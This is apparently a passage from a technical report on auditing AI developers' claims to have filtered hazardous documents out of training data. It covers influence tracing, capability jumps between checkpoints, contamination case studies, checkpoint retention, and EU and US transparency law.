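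Testing what the model knows avoids the dependence on wording, but the model may have learned the same facts from lawful sources.

Replay doesn't depend on wording either, so it can expose secret training on a paraphrase as well as on the original document. But if the developer lists the paraphrase in the record as ordinary text, the replay will match, because the model did train on it. The auditor then has to find out where the text came from, which repeating the training can't show.

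## Tracing a model's knowledge back to documents through checkpoints

If a model correctly answers questions about a subject that its developer claims to have filtered out, it may have learned the answers from supposedly excluded documents or from lawful ones on related subjects. Influence tracing estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. If the estimates were accurate enough, an auditor could check whether the declared documents account for the model's answers.

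### Adding up small effects

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called TracIn. If each training step uses one document, TracIn credits that document with the reduction in the model's loss on a test question during that step (a negative number if the loss rises). A document's influence on the question is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used it. The influences of all the documents add up exactly to the total reduction in the loss on the question during training.

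Measuring this directly would mean testing the question after every step, so TracIn estimates it from gradients. The gradient of a loss, written ∇ℓ, has one number for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the loss on question q changes by about ∇ℓ(w, q) · Δw. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. In the simplest form of training, a step on document z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(w, z), where η is the learning rate. The step therefore lowers the loss on the question by about

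η ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, q)

In a real step with a batch of b documents, each document gets 1/b of this. An auditor who has only checkpoints calculates both gradients at each checkpoint and adds up the results:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(Wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(Wᵢ, q)

The formula assumes that the model trains on every document once between one checkpoint and the next. A document may appear only once in a pretraining run, so an auditor who knows the data order could use just the first checkpoint saved after the model trains on it.

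Here is the calculation for a model with two weights, using invented numbers:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Gradient for the question | (3, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Gradient for document A | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient for document B | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) |

For document A, the first checkpoint gives 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05 and the second gives 0.005 × (2 + 0) = 0.01, for a total of 0.06. For document B, they give 0.01 × (−3 − 2) = −0.05 and 0.005 × (2 + 2) = 0.02, for a total of −0.03. By this estimate, A lowered the loss on the question and B raised it. An auditor with only the second checkpoint would have ranked B above A. In a test on a small image classifier, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step estimates better than the last one did.

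### Working from the final model or from the text

Influence functions need only the final model. They estimate how its weights, and so its answers, would differ if the training data had included one more copy of a document:

influence = ∇ℓ(W, q) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(W, z)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper found that a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

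The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach. If the data contains ten copies of a page, the formula assigns each copy little influence, because removing one changes little even if the ten together taught the model a fact. TracIn instead credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

Text matching uses no gradients. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for the Allen Institute's models, searches trillions of training tokens for passages that share exact wording with a model's output. A match shows that the wording was in the data, but not that the model's answer depended on it. Small edits also break matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after variables in the code were renamed, OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets but poorly on snippets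 longer than 15 tokens.

### What happens when the traced documents are removed

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers through its entire pretraining set of 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, works on the final checkpoint. It compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the index of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. When they tested it on individual facts, TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages included one that stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But the passages that influence an answer are often not the ones that state it. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more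 than 2.5 times as much as the keyword search's did.

That single step was a substitute for the real test, which is to remove the passages and train again. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would have been too expensive. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did retrain, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on a small Wikipedia dataset. They trained 400 models, then compared the measured losses on 50 test texts with the losses that four methods predicted:

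| Method | What it needs | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (2025) reports nearly perfect predictions of the effect of removing 1% of the training data, and worse predictions at 20%. The method is this accurate because it repeats the training and then works backwards through every step, which takes more computation than a full replay. An auditor with a series of checkpoints could use something like SOURCE, but its predictions are much weaker.

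Other removal experiments show that highly ranked text usually matters more than random text, but the size of the difference varies widely. Quirke and colleagues also ran the experiment most relevant to a filtering claim. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered 7-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that helped it most on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

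Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed the documents that each attribution method ranked highest for a set of facts, then retrained the model. Accuracy on those facts dropped by 30% with EK-FAC and by 8% with TRAK, another gradient method. Changing how the methods calculate gradients and combine the scores of individual tokens increased the drop to 46% for EK-FAC, and changing the gradients alone increased it to 40% for TRAK. Attribution can work less well for behaviour than for facts. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe an experiment on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model in which removing the 10% of documents ranked most responsible for toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%.

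Much of the text that shapes what a model learns is only indirectly related to it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical rules in 67-million-parameter models. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data. The retrained models' accuracy on the rule fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than that of models trained without similar sentences chosen at random.

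### Scoring the excluded documents

All these methods rank only the documents they are given. If a developer trained on a hazardous manual and left it out of the record, the manual gets no score, and the methods may attribute what the model learned from it to declared documents that resemble it. An auditor therefore cannot use tracing to identify an undeclared document without already having a copy.

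An auditor who has the documents that the filter rejected can score them. Garima and colleagues point out that the TracIn formula works for a document outside the training data, but the score then estimates how much the document would have helped if the developer had used it around the times of the checkpoints. A clear explanation of a hazardous procedure would get a high score whether or not the model ever trained on it.

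Training on a document can even lower its score. Yu and colleagues show that the usual gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns it. If memorization raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the token contributes about a fifth as much, other things being equal.

The scores are more useful for deciding which rejected documents to test first, in place of the filter's own scores. The auditor could rank the list by influence on a set of hazardous questions and run the memorization tests on the top few thousand. Calculating a gradient takes about as much computation as training on the same text. For 100,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, using one checkpoint would take about as much computation as training on 500 million tokens, or 1% of the OLMo 2 stage described earlier. Using all 24 of that run's checkpoints would take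 24%.

Gradients might also show directly whether a model trained on a document. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes a test for models that handle images and text, based on the finding that gradients are more consistent for examples used in training than for unused ones. The test needs confirmed examples of both kinds. An auditor could take these from the declared and held-out texts, but only from those that closely resemble the hazardous documents.

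### Whether unexplained knowledge points to hidden data

TracIn's bookkeeping suggests a test that doesn't require the hidden documents. If the influences of all training documents add up to the total fall in the loss on a question, then the influences of the declared documents should fall short when the developer used others. For a segment, the gap would be

gap = (loss on q before − loss on q after) − Σ TracIn(z, q) over the declared documents

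Suppose the loss on a hazardous question falls from 3.20 to 2.60 during a segment, and the declared documents account for an estimated 0.45 of that 0.60 drop. The remaining 0.15 might come from hidden documents. But Garima and colleagues designed TracIn to explain predictions and find mislabelled data. The documents' contributions add up exactly to the change in loss only in their idealized version, which trains on one document per step.

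The methods that rank documents best can't be used for this sum. TrackStar rescales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages rank highest. In the search through the full pretraining collection, a version without this rescaling found a passage stating the fact for only 1.5% of facts, compared with 39% when rescaling was added. But the rescaled scores measure only how well two gradients align, so they no longer add up to a change in loss. An auditor using them could notice only that no declared document stands out.

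That can easily happen to an honest developer, because a model may learn something from many small influences. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences with only one half. The first model learned about 660 of the facts that the data supported, and the second failed on only 261 of those. The second model presumably learned the others from related facts, general patterns and sentences that the filter missed. Even for facts that depended on the removed sentences, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact were the right kind.

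Tracing is also harder when many documents state the same fact in different words. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. When each fact appeared in 50, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%.

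Approximation error could also produce a gap. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimates that follow the course of training with the results of leaving examples out. The estimates were less accurate at higher learning rates and for examples used long before the end of the run. They were almost perfect over very short stretches of training, which favours closely spaced checkpoints. Chance also affects the scores. *Small edits, large models* (2026) notes that a document's score depends on the order of training, and therefore accepts a document's rank only if it recurs in a substantial share of five differently ordered runs.

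Deng and colleagues found that the largest correctable error came from ignoring the optimizer. Most methods assume that each step follows the plain gradient, but AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, adjusts each weight's update using running statistics of that weight's gradients. Accounting for this raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both at the lowest learning rate tested. At the highest rate, the Llama correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. An auditor needs the optimizer's state to make this correction and would have to recover it some other way if the checkpoints don't include it. Even with the correction, the estimates may be poor.

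### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether a gap can reveal hidden documents, researchers would have to measure how large it gets when nothing is hidden. They could train small models from the same starting weights and compare five cases:

| Case | Training data | Documents scored | What the gap would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declared | Declared | The method's ordinary error |
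| 2 | Declared | Declared, without the optimizer's state | The added error from the missing state |
| 3 | Declared, with the subject spread over many documents | Declared | The effect of many small influences |
| 4 | Declared and hidden | Declared | Hidden documents plus ordinary error |
| 5 | Declared and hidden | Declared and hidden | Whether adding the hidden documents closes the gap |

The test would work if, across several random seeds, the gap were reliably larger in case 4 than in cases 1 to 3 and shrank to its ordinary size in case 5. The declared data should include lawful documents on related subjects, as it would in a real audit.

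Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues came closest. They trained models with and without known sentences, but always included those sentences among the candidates. Quirke and colleagues likewise scored all the biology text they had used for fine-tuning. Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to tell a wrong explanation from a faulty estimate, but their paper is a proposal with no new experiments.

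In an actual audit, replay would answer the question more directly. The auditor could replay the suspicious segment and ask the resulting model the same hazardous questions. If it did about as well as the reported checkpoint, the declared data would be enough to explain the knowledge gained in that segment. Influence estimates could help choose which segment to replay, but only if they take much less computation than replay. Scoring every declared document in a segment at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as replaying the segment. Scoring a random 1% would take far less, but would probably miss most of the few documents that matter for a specialized question.

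## Sudden capability gains between checkpoints as a sign of undeclared data

An auditor can also look for undeclared data by testing what the model can do at each checkpoint. If the model suddenly gets much better at virology questions during a segment whose declared data contain little virology, the developer may have trained it on undeclared data. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the hidden documents, and the test works even if the developer rewrote or translated them, as long as the model learned their content.

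The auditor has to give every checkpoint the same test, forecast each score from the declared data, and know how much scores normally vary. A rise is unexplained only if the score exceeds the forecast by more than normal variation and forecast error can account for.

### How much scores vary between checkpoints

Test scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next even in ordinary training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested the checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

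Scores on other tests vary much less. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a one-billion-parameter model's scores on ARC-Challenge stayed within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models that differed only in their starting weights or data order. Tests whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the late checkpoints of a single run. An auditor can therefore estimate the normal variation for a test from the developer's own checkpoints.

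Forecasting the score is harder. Heineman and colleagues used smaller models to predict the final scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Their predictions for four tests, including MMLU, were off by about 2% to 3% of the true score. An auditor would need a forecast for a single segment, in which the score may change by less than that error.

An auditor can't easily extrapolate from the weights themselves. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) tests how well recent weight changes predict the next ones, using image classifiers and Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Changes in the large matrices that hold most of a model's weights were mostly unpredictable. Small groups of weights within them were more predictable, but these groups changed during training. The study measured weights and not abilities, so an auditor can't use it to work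 out what test score to expect.

The order in which models learn skills may be more useful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that this order was quite consistent across models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when their families and training data differed. It suggests monitoring training for abilities that appear earlier than expected from this order. A model that could answer advanced virology questions before basic ones would be worth investigating.

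### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Critics replied that many of these sudden gains come from the scoring rule. All-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 35%.

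A smoother scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the correct option is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions, because it can rise without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) still found sharp improvements on MMLU when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options.

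Most of this dispute concerns models of different sizes, but real jumps also occur between checkpoints of a single model, which are what an audit compares. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing varied from run to run, and some small models never learned the task. The jumps coincided with new attention patterns, which determine what earlier words the model draws on. Copying these patterns into the checkpoint before a jump gave that checkpoint most of the ability.

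Some jumps follow a detectable earlier change in the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that after 1.07 billion training tokens, five Pythia models benefited very little from repetition in a random sequence. At the next checkpoint examined, after about 2.1 billion, they benefited greatly. A simpler attention pattern that this skill depends on was already present at the earlier checkpoint. In 30 very small models, the pattern appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill. If an auditor finds such a precursor before a jump, ordinary learning becomes a more likely explanation. The method works only for abilities with a known precursor, so it is hard to apply to knowledge of hazardous biology.

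A test of hazardous biology covers many separate facts, so its average score should normally rise more smoothly than the score on a test of a single skill. But the score can jump if the model learns to handle the type of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at verifying statements only at the checkpoint from its long-context stage. An auditor who used only one type of question could mistake learning to answer that type for gaining new knowledge.

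### Innocent causes and how to check them

An honest developer's records can contain several kinds of jump, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A new data mixture | Continue from the earlier checkpoint on the old mixture, with the same learning rates |
| A falling learning rate | Continue on the old mixture twice, with and without the fall |
| The start of mid-training | Repeat part of the stage with and without the declared texts on the subject |
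| Training on longer contexts | Compare the gains on short and long prompts |
| A scoring rule with a threshold | Measure how well the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Practice with the question format | Ask for the same facts in other formats, and test harmless subjects in the same format |
| Test questions in the declared data | Search for exact and reworded copies, and retest with new questions |

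The first three often happen together, because many developers switch to better data just as they start lowering the learning rate. The developers of Marin 32B, an open model, in effect separated the change in data from the change in learning rate by running the last 32,000 steps twice from the same checkpoint. The second run used the same learning rates as the first but different mathematics data, some added Python code and a better method of shuffling. The model scored 29.3% on HumanEval, a programming test, after the first run and 42.7% after the second. So changes in declared data and its order can move a score by 13 points.

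Training on the question format can have effects of similar size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and 19 points higher on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Both gaps disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material. The MMLU gap also nearly disappeared when the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer instead of having it choose from a list. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

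Test questions often end up in training data by accident. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports screening the models' post-training data against 30 benchmarks and finding material related to 6.0% of the questions, across 22 of the benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports finding reworded test questions in the training data for Olmo 3. Besides searching the data, an auditor can show the model a few questions from a benchmark and let it continue. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their options and answers.

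### What contamination cases reveal

Studies of benchmark contamination are the closest available evidence on whether undeclared data produce a visible jump, because researchers know which texts entered training and which score they should affect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added questions and answers from four benchmarks to OLMo-7B's training data, with each appearing four times. The model's accuracy on them immediately rose by an average of 17 points. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 87% of the gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. An auditor who had only the later checkpoint might therefore miss a jump that would be obvious in a checkpoint from just after the insertion.

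Single exposures had much smaller effects. In preliminary experiments with small models, inserting test questions once often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error. Hazardous documents would probably have even less effect per exposure, because they wouldn't contain the auditor's questions word for word.

The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, missed a real leak while watching the model's benchmark curves. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that their software treated the test questions of GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, as training data because the file was labelled "train". Reworded versions entered the phase of training in which the learning rate falls, as part of a source that made up about 0.05% of the data. The score on GPQA's hardest subset rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%,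 with no jump when the leaked questions came in. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points in the same phase, so the GPQA gain didn't stand out. Outsiders discovered the leak by reading the published dataset. Without a run that excluded the questions, nobody can say how much of the 11-point gain they caused.

Contamination can also lower a score. Marin's first attempt at the final phase accidentally included GSM8K test questions, and the model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model under the standard prompt. It did much better with another prompt. This odd result led the developers to the leak. They concluded that the model had learned the questions in one format and that calculation marks in the other had disrupted its answers. An auditor should therefore investigate unexpected drops and large differences between prompts as well as gains.

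Marin's training loss also shifted near step 190,000 while its loss on held-out text stayed the same. The developers had not changed the data mixture. They traced the shift to poor shuffling, which had grouped similar texts together. Undeclared batches might cause a similar shift. But a dishonest developer could alter the loss curve before handing it over, and an auditor can recompute the losses only at the saved checkpoints.

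### A rise from 27% to 31%

Suppose a test of hazardous biology has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the score rises from 27% to 31% between two checkpoints. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.40 points for the first score and 1.46 for the second. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.40² + 1.46²) ≈ 2.03 points

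The rise is 1.97 times this, so chance would produce a difference at least as large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. If the auditor checks all 143 gaps in a run with 144 checkpoints, a model that only guesses would show about three rises of this size or larger.

Both checkpoints answered the same questions, so the auditor can improve the test by counting the answers that changed. The model gained 40 correct answers overall. If 100 answers changed, 70 went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. If 400 changed, the split was 220 to 180, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is again about 5%.

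Even the more convincing result shows only that the two checkpoints differ on these questions. They may differ because scores normally fluctuate during training. If the score varied as much as the multiple-choice score in the study by Nishida and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. A rise of 4 points or more would occur about one time in six. If the score varied as little as ARC-Challenge did in *Signal and Noise*, the same rise would be very unusual.

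Averaging several checkpoints makes a lasting gain easier to detect. With five checkpoints on each side, the standard deviation falls from 4.1 to 1.8 if scores vary independently, so a lasting 4-point rise becomes about 2.2 standard deviations. However, averaging can hide a gain that fades quickly, like the one from the inserted benchmark questions.

Guessing would give 25%, with a standard error of 1.37 points, so 27% is compatible with guessing but the final score of 31% is not. However, the model may have learned to rule out implausible options, or learned related biology from lawful texts, so we can't tell from the rise which data caused it. Even a much larger jump would be a reason to replay the segment, but it wouldn't prove hidden training.

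### When hidden training produces no jump

A developer that adds hazardous documents slowly could avoid a sudden jump in capability. *Deep Ignorance* reports training models only until they reached about 50% on a four-option test of biology related to weapons, which is 25 points above guessing. Its unfiltered model reached that score after 550 billion tokens. If the score had risen steadily, it would have gained about 0.1 points per 2.1 billion tokens, the length of an OLMo 2 segment. On a test with 1,000 questions, that is one more correct answer per checkpoint. The real curve was probably less even, but a model could acquire all of this knowledge without a suspicious jump between checkpoints.

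Spreading the documents out might also help the model retain them. When Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch, repeating test questions at even intervals raised accuracy more than concentrating them near the beginning or end of training.

An auditor could detect hidden data added gradually by comparing the model's whole capability curve with the curve of a reference model trained on the declared data, since a small excess in each segment would add up. This would require repeating much of the training, unless a smaller model gave a good enough forecast. Random replay is more practical in this case, since it works best against hidden data spread over the whole run. Testing capabilities is more useful when a developer concentrates its hidden training in one or two segments.

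## How many checkpoints are kept and who may see them

The tests described so far work only if the developer saved checkpoints during training, kept them afterwards and lets an auditor examine them. Once training ends, developers have little reason to keep more than the last checkpoint.

### Spacing and storage

With closely spaced checkpoints, an auditor can measure a text's trace before it fades, calculate a tighter skipped-data bound and replay shorter segments.

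Long segments are a disadvantage even if the auditor's total computation stays the same. Suppose a developer altered ten neighbouring segments in a run of 150. An auditor who replays ten segments at random has a 51% chance of picking at least one altered segment. If the developer had saved a tenth as many checkpoints, the same computation would cover only one of 15 long segments. If all the alterations fell inside one long segment, the auditor would have a 7% chance of choosing it.

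A full checkpoint at 32-bit precision takes about 12 bytes per parameter: 4 for the weight and 8 for the two running averages that AdamW keeps for it. A model with one trillion parameters needs 12 terabytes per checkpoint, or 1.8 petabytes for 150 checkpoints. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $430,000 a year, which a company training models of this size can afford. For a one-billion-parameter model, all 150 would fit on a 2-terabyte disk.

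Saving the files also takes time. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning that one company does for another, measured a write speed of 365 megabytes per second. At that speed, one device would need about nine hours to write 12 terabytes, and a thousand in parallel would need 33 seconds.

A developer can save space by keeping full checkpoints only for segments that an auditor might replay, and 16-bit copies of the weights for the rest. Memorization tests need only the weights, and a 16-bit copy takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 300 terabytes for 150 checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model. However, 16-bit rounding could spoil the distance check late in a run, when the weights barely move.

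### Keeping less than everything

The least demanding precaution is for the developer to send the auditor a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is saved. The developer then can't substitute a different file later. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, so 150 of them take less than 5 kilobytes. Su and colleagues designed a system in which the developer commits to checkpoints at fixed intervals and reveals only the intervals that the auditors draw. The system uses a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. With 150 checkpoints, the developer needs to supply only eight other hashes to prove that a checkpoint belongs to the tree.

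The same system requires a deposit from the developer, which can make up for a low chance of detection. If cheating is worth $1 million and an audit has a 5% chance of exposing it, a forfeitable deposit of more than $19 million makes cheating unprofitable on average.

Liu and Sharma bound the chance that an auditor fails to notice that a checkpoint differs from the one the developer committed to. If a share g of the weights differs and the auditor compares q randomly chosen weights, this chance is at most about (1 − g)^q. When 1% of the weights differ, an auditor who compares 300 weights misses the difference about 5% of the time. Further training usually changes a large share of the weights, so the auditor would need few comparisons to detect it.

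A verifier can't use a checkpoint's hash without the file it was computed from, but the developer can sometimes rebuild a missing file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that saves weights and optimizer state only once every few blocks of steps. To verify a block between checkpoints, the system recomputes the missing state from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

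*ReplayAudit* shows that saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but makes an auditor repeat more training steps. Its run has 200 steps, and each checkpoint takes 39 megabytes. Saving every 10 steps produces 21 files totaling 824 megabytes, and an auditor checking a random step has to repeat 5.5 steps on average. Saving every 100 steps produces only 3 files totaling 118 megabytes, but raises the average to 50.5 steps. A rebuilt checkpoint will match its hash only if the replay is exact.

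Another option is to keep only randomly chosen segments. The scheme in *SciCheck* commits to one pass over the data at a time, which needs 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint until the end. For one 300,000-parameter network, peak storage fell from 2,312 to 140 megabytes. For a trillion-parameter model, keeping five segments would require at most ten checkpoints, or 120 terabytes.

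The developer has to learn which segments to keep during training. A cheater who knows that no more segments will be drawn can safely falsify the rest. The auditor can avoid this by drawing each segment independently, say with a 5% probability, so that any later segment could still be drawn.

Deleting checkpoints also destroys evidence that an auditor may need later. If an employee names particular hazardous documents a year after training, the auditor can test them only on the checkpoints that remain. Keeping weight-only copies of all the checkpoints would let the auditor test the documents on every one. The developer could also rerun a suspicious segment and save checkpoints more often, as Choi and colleagues propose, but it would need the full checkpoint from the start of the segment and hardware that still gives similar enough results.

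### What developers publish

Several open projects already publish much of what an auditor would need:

| Model | Checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 per model, mostly 1,000 steps apart, without optimizer state | Exact data order |
| OLMo 2 | Intermediate ones, including a full one from before mid-training | Data, code and the seed for the order |
| Marin 32B | Intermediate ones | Data mixture, code and logs |
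| Apertus | Intermediate ones | Code to rebuild the data |
| Open-1B | One for every 100 steps | Data, and a hash for every step |
| gpt-oss | Final weights only | General description |

This openness let outsiders find the apparently mislabelled Pythia model and the leaked test questions in Soofi S.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on their leading models, but not the models' intermediate checkpoints or the order of their training data. Outsiders can check little of what such reports contain. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 model creators and found that only 21% could be verified directly from released material. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the method and lack of access.

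Developers could at least keep better internal records. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a tamper-evident ledger that links each released checkpoint to its dataset versions, training settings and test results. It would also record who approved the run and any exceptions for particular data sources. An auditor could then see who had allowed a rejected source back in, provided that person recorded the decision honestly.

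### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. Developers must publish it by the time they release the model in the EU, and can give less detail about licensed data, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

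These summaries are far too coarse to test a filtering claim. For each type of data, they give a size band, the date when collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about kinds of source, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that collects them. A few hundred hidden documents would not change any of these entries. The duty also has a different purpose, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes as especially to help people exercise copyright and data protection rights.

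The Act separately requires technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can demand. Under Annex XI, this must cover where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. That is closer to what an auditor needs, but neither the annex nor the template requires checkpoints or the data order. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers do little to help an auditor repeat a training run if the developer has already deleted the checkpoints.

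The largest companies have complied poorly with the summary duty. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published summaries. They gave Apertus top marks throughout and failed only the summary for Microsoft's Phi. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and suspected that these companies were taking advantage of the year before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models for which the lab found no summary.

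The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents.

### American laws and the FRONTIER Act

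California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. They must state whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, but the law does not set up an audit of their answers.

Another Californian law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Secret training on excluded documents would not normally count as a critical safety incident. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a false claim about data filtering. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports.

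The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further by requiring outside audits. Developers that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months.

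Under the bill, auditors would have access to all records they reasonably need. For the yearly audit, the developer could make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. The licensed organizations would have somewhat stronger rights, because any restrictions on them would have to be narrowly tailored to protect business secrets.

The bill would require a developer to report its risk assessments, and any other steps it took under its safety framework, before releasing a new model. If the framework included data filtering, the report should cover it, and a knowingly false statement about the filtering could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

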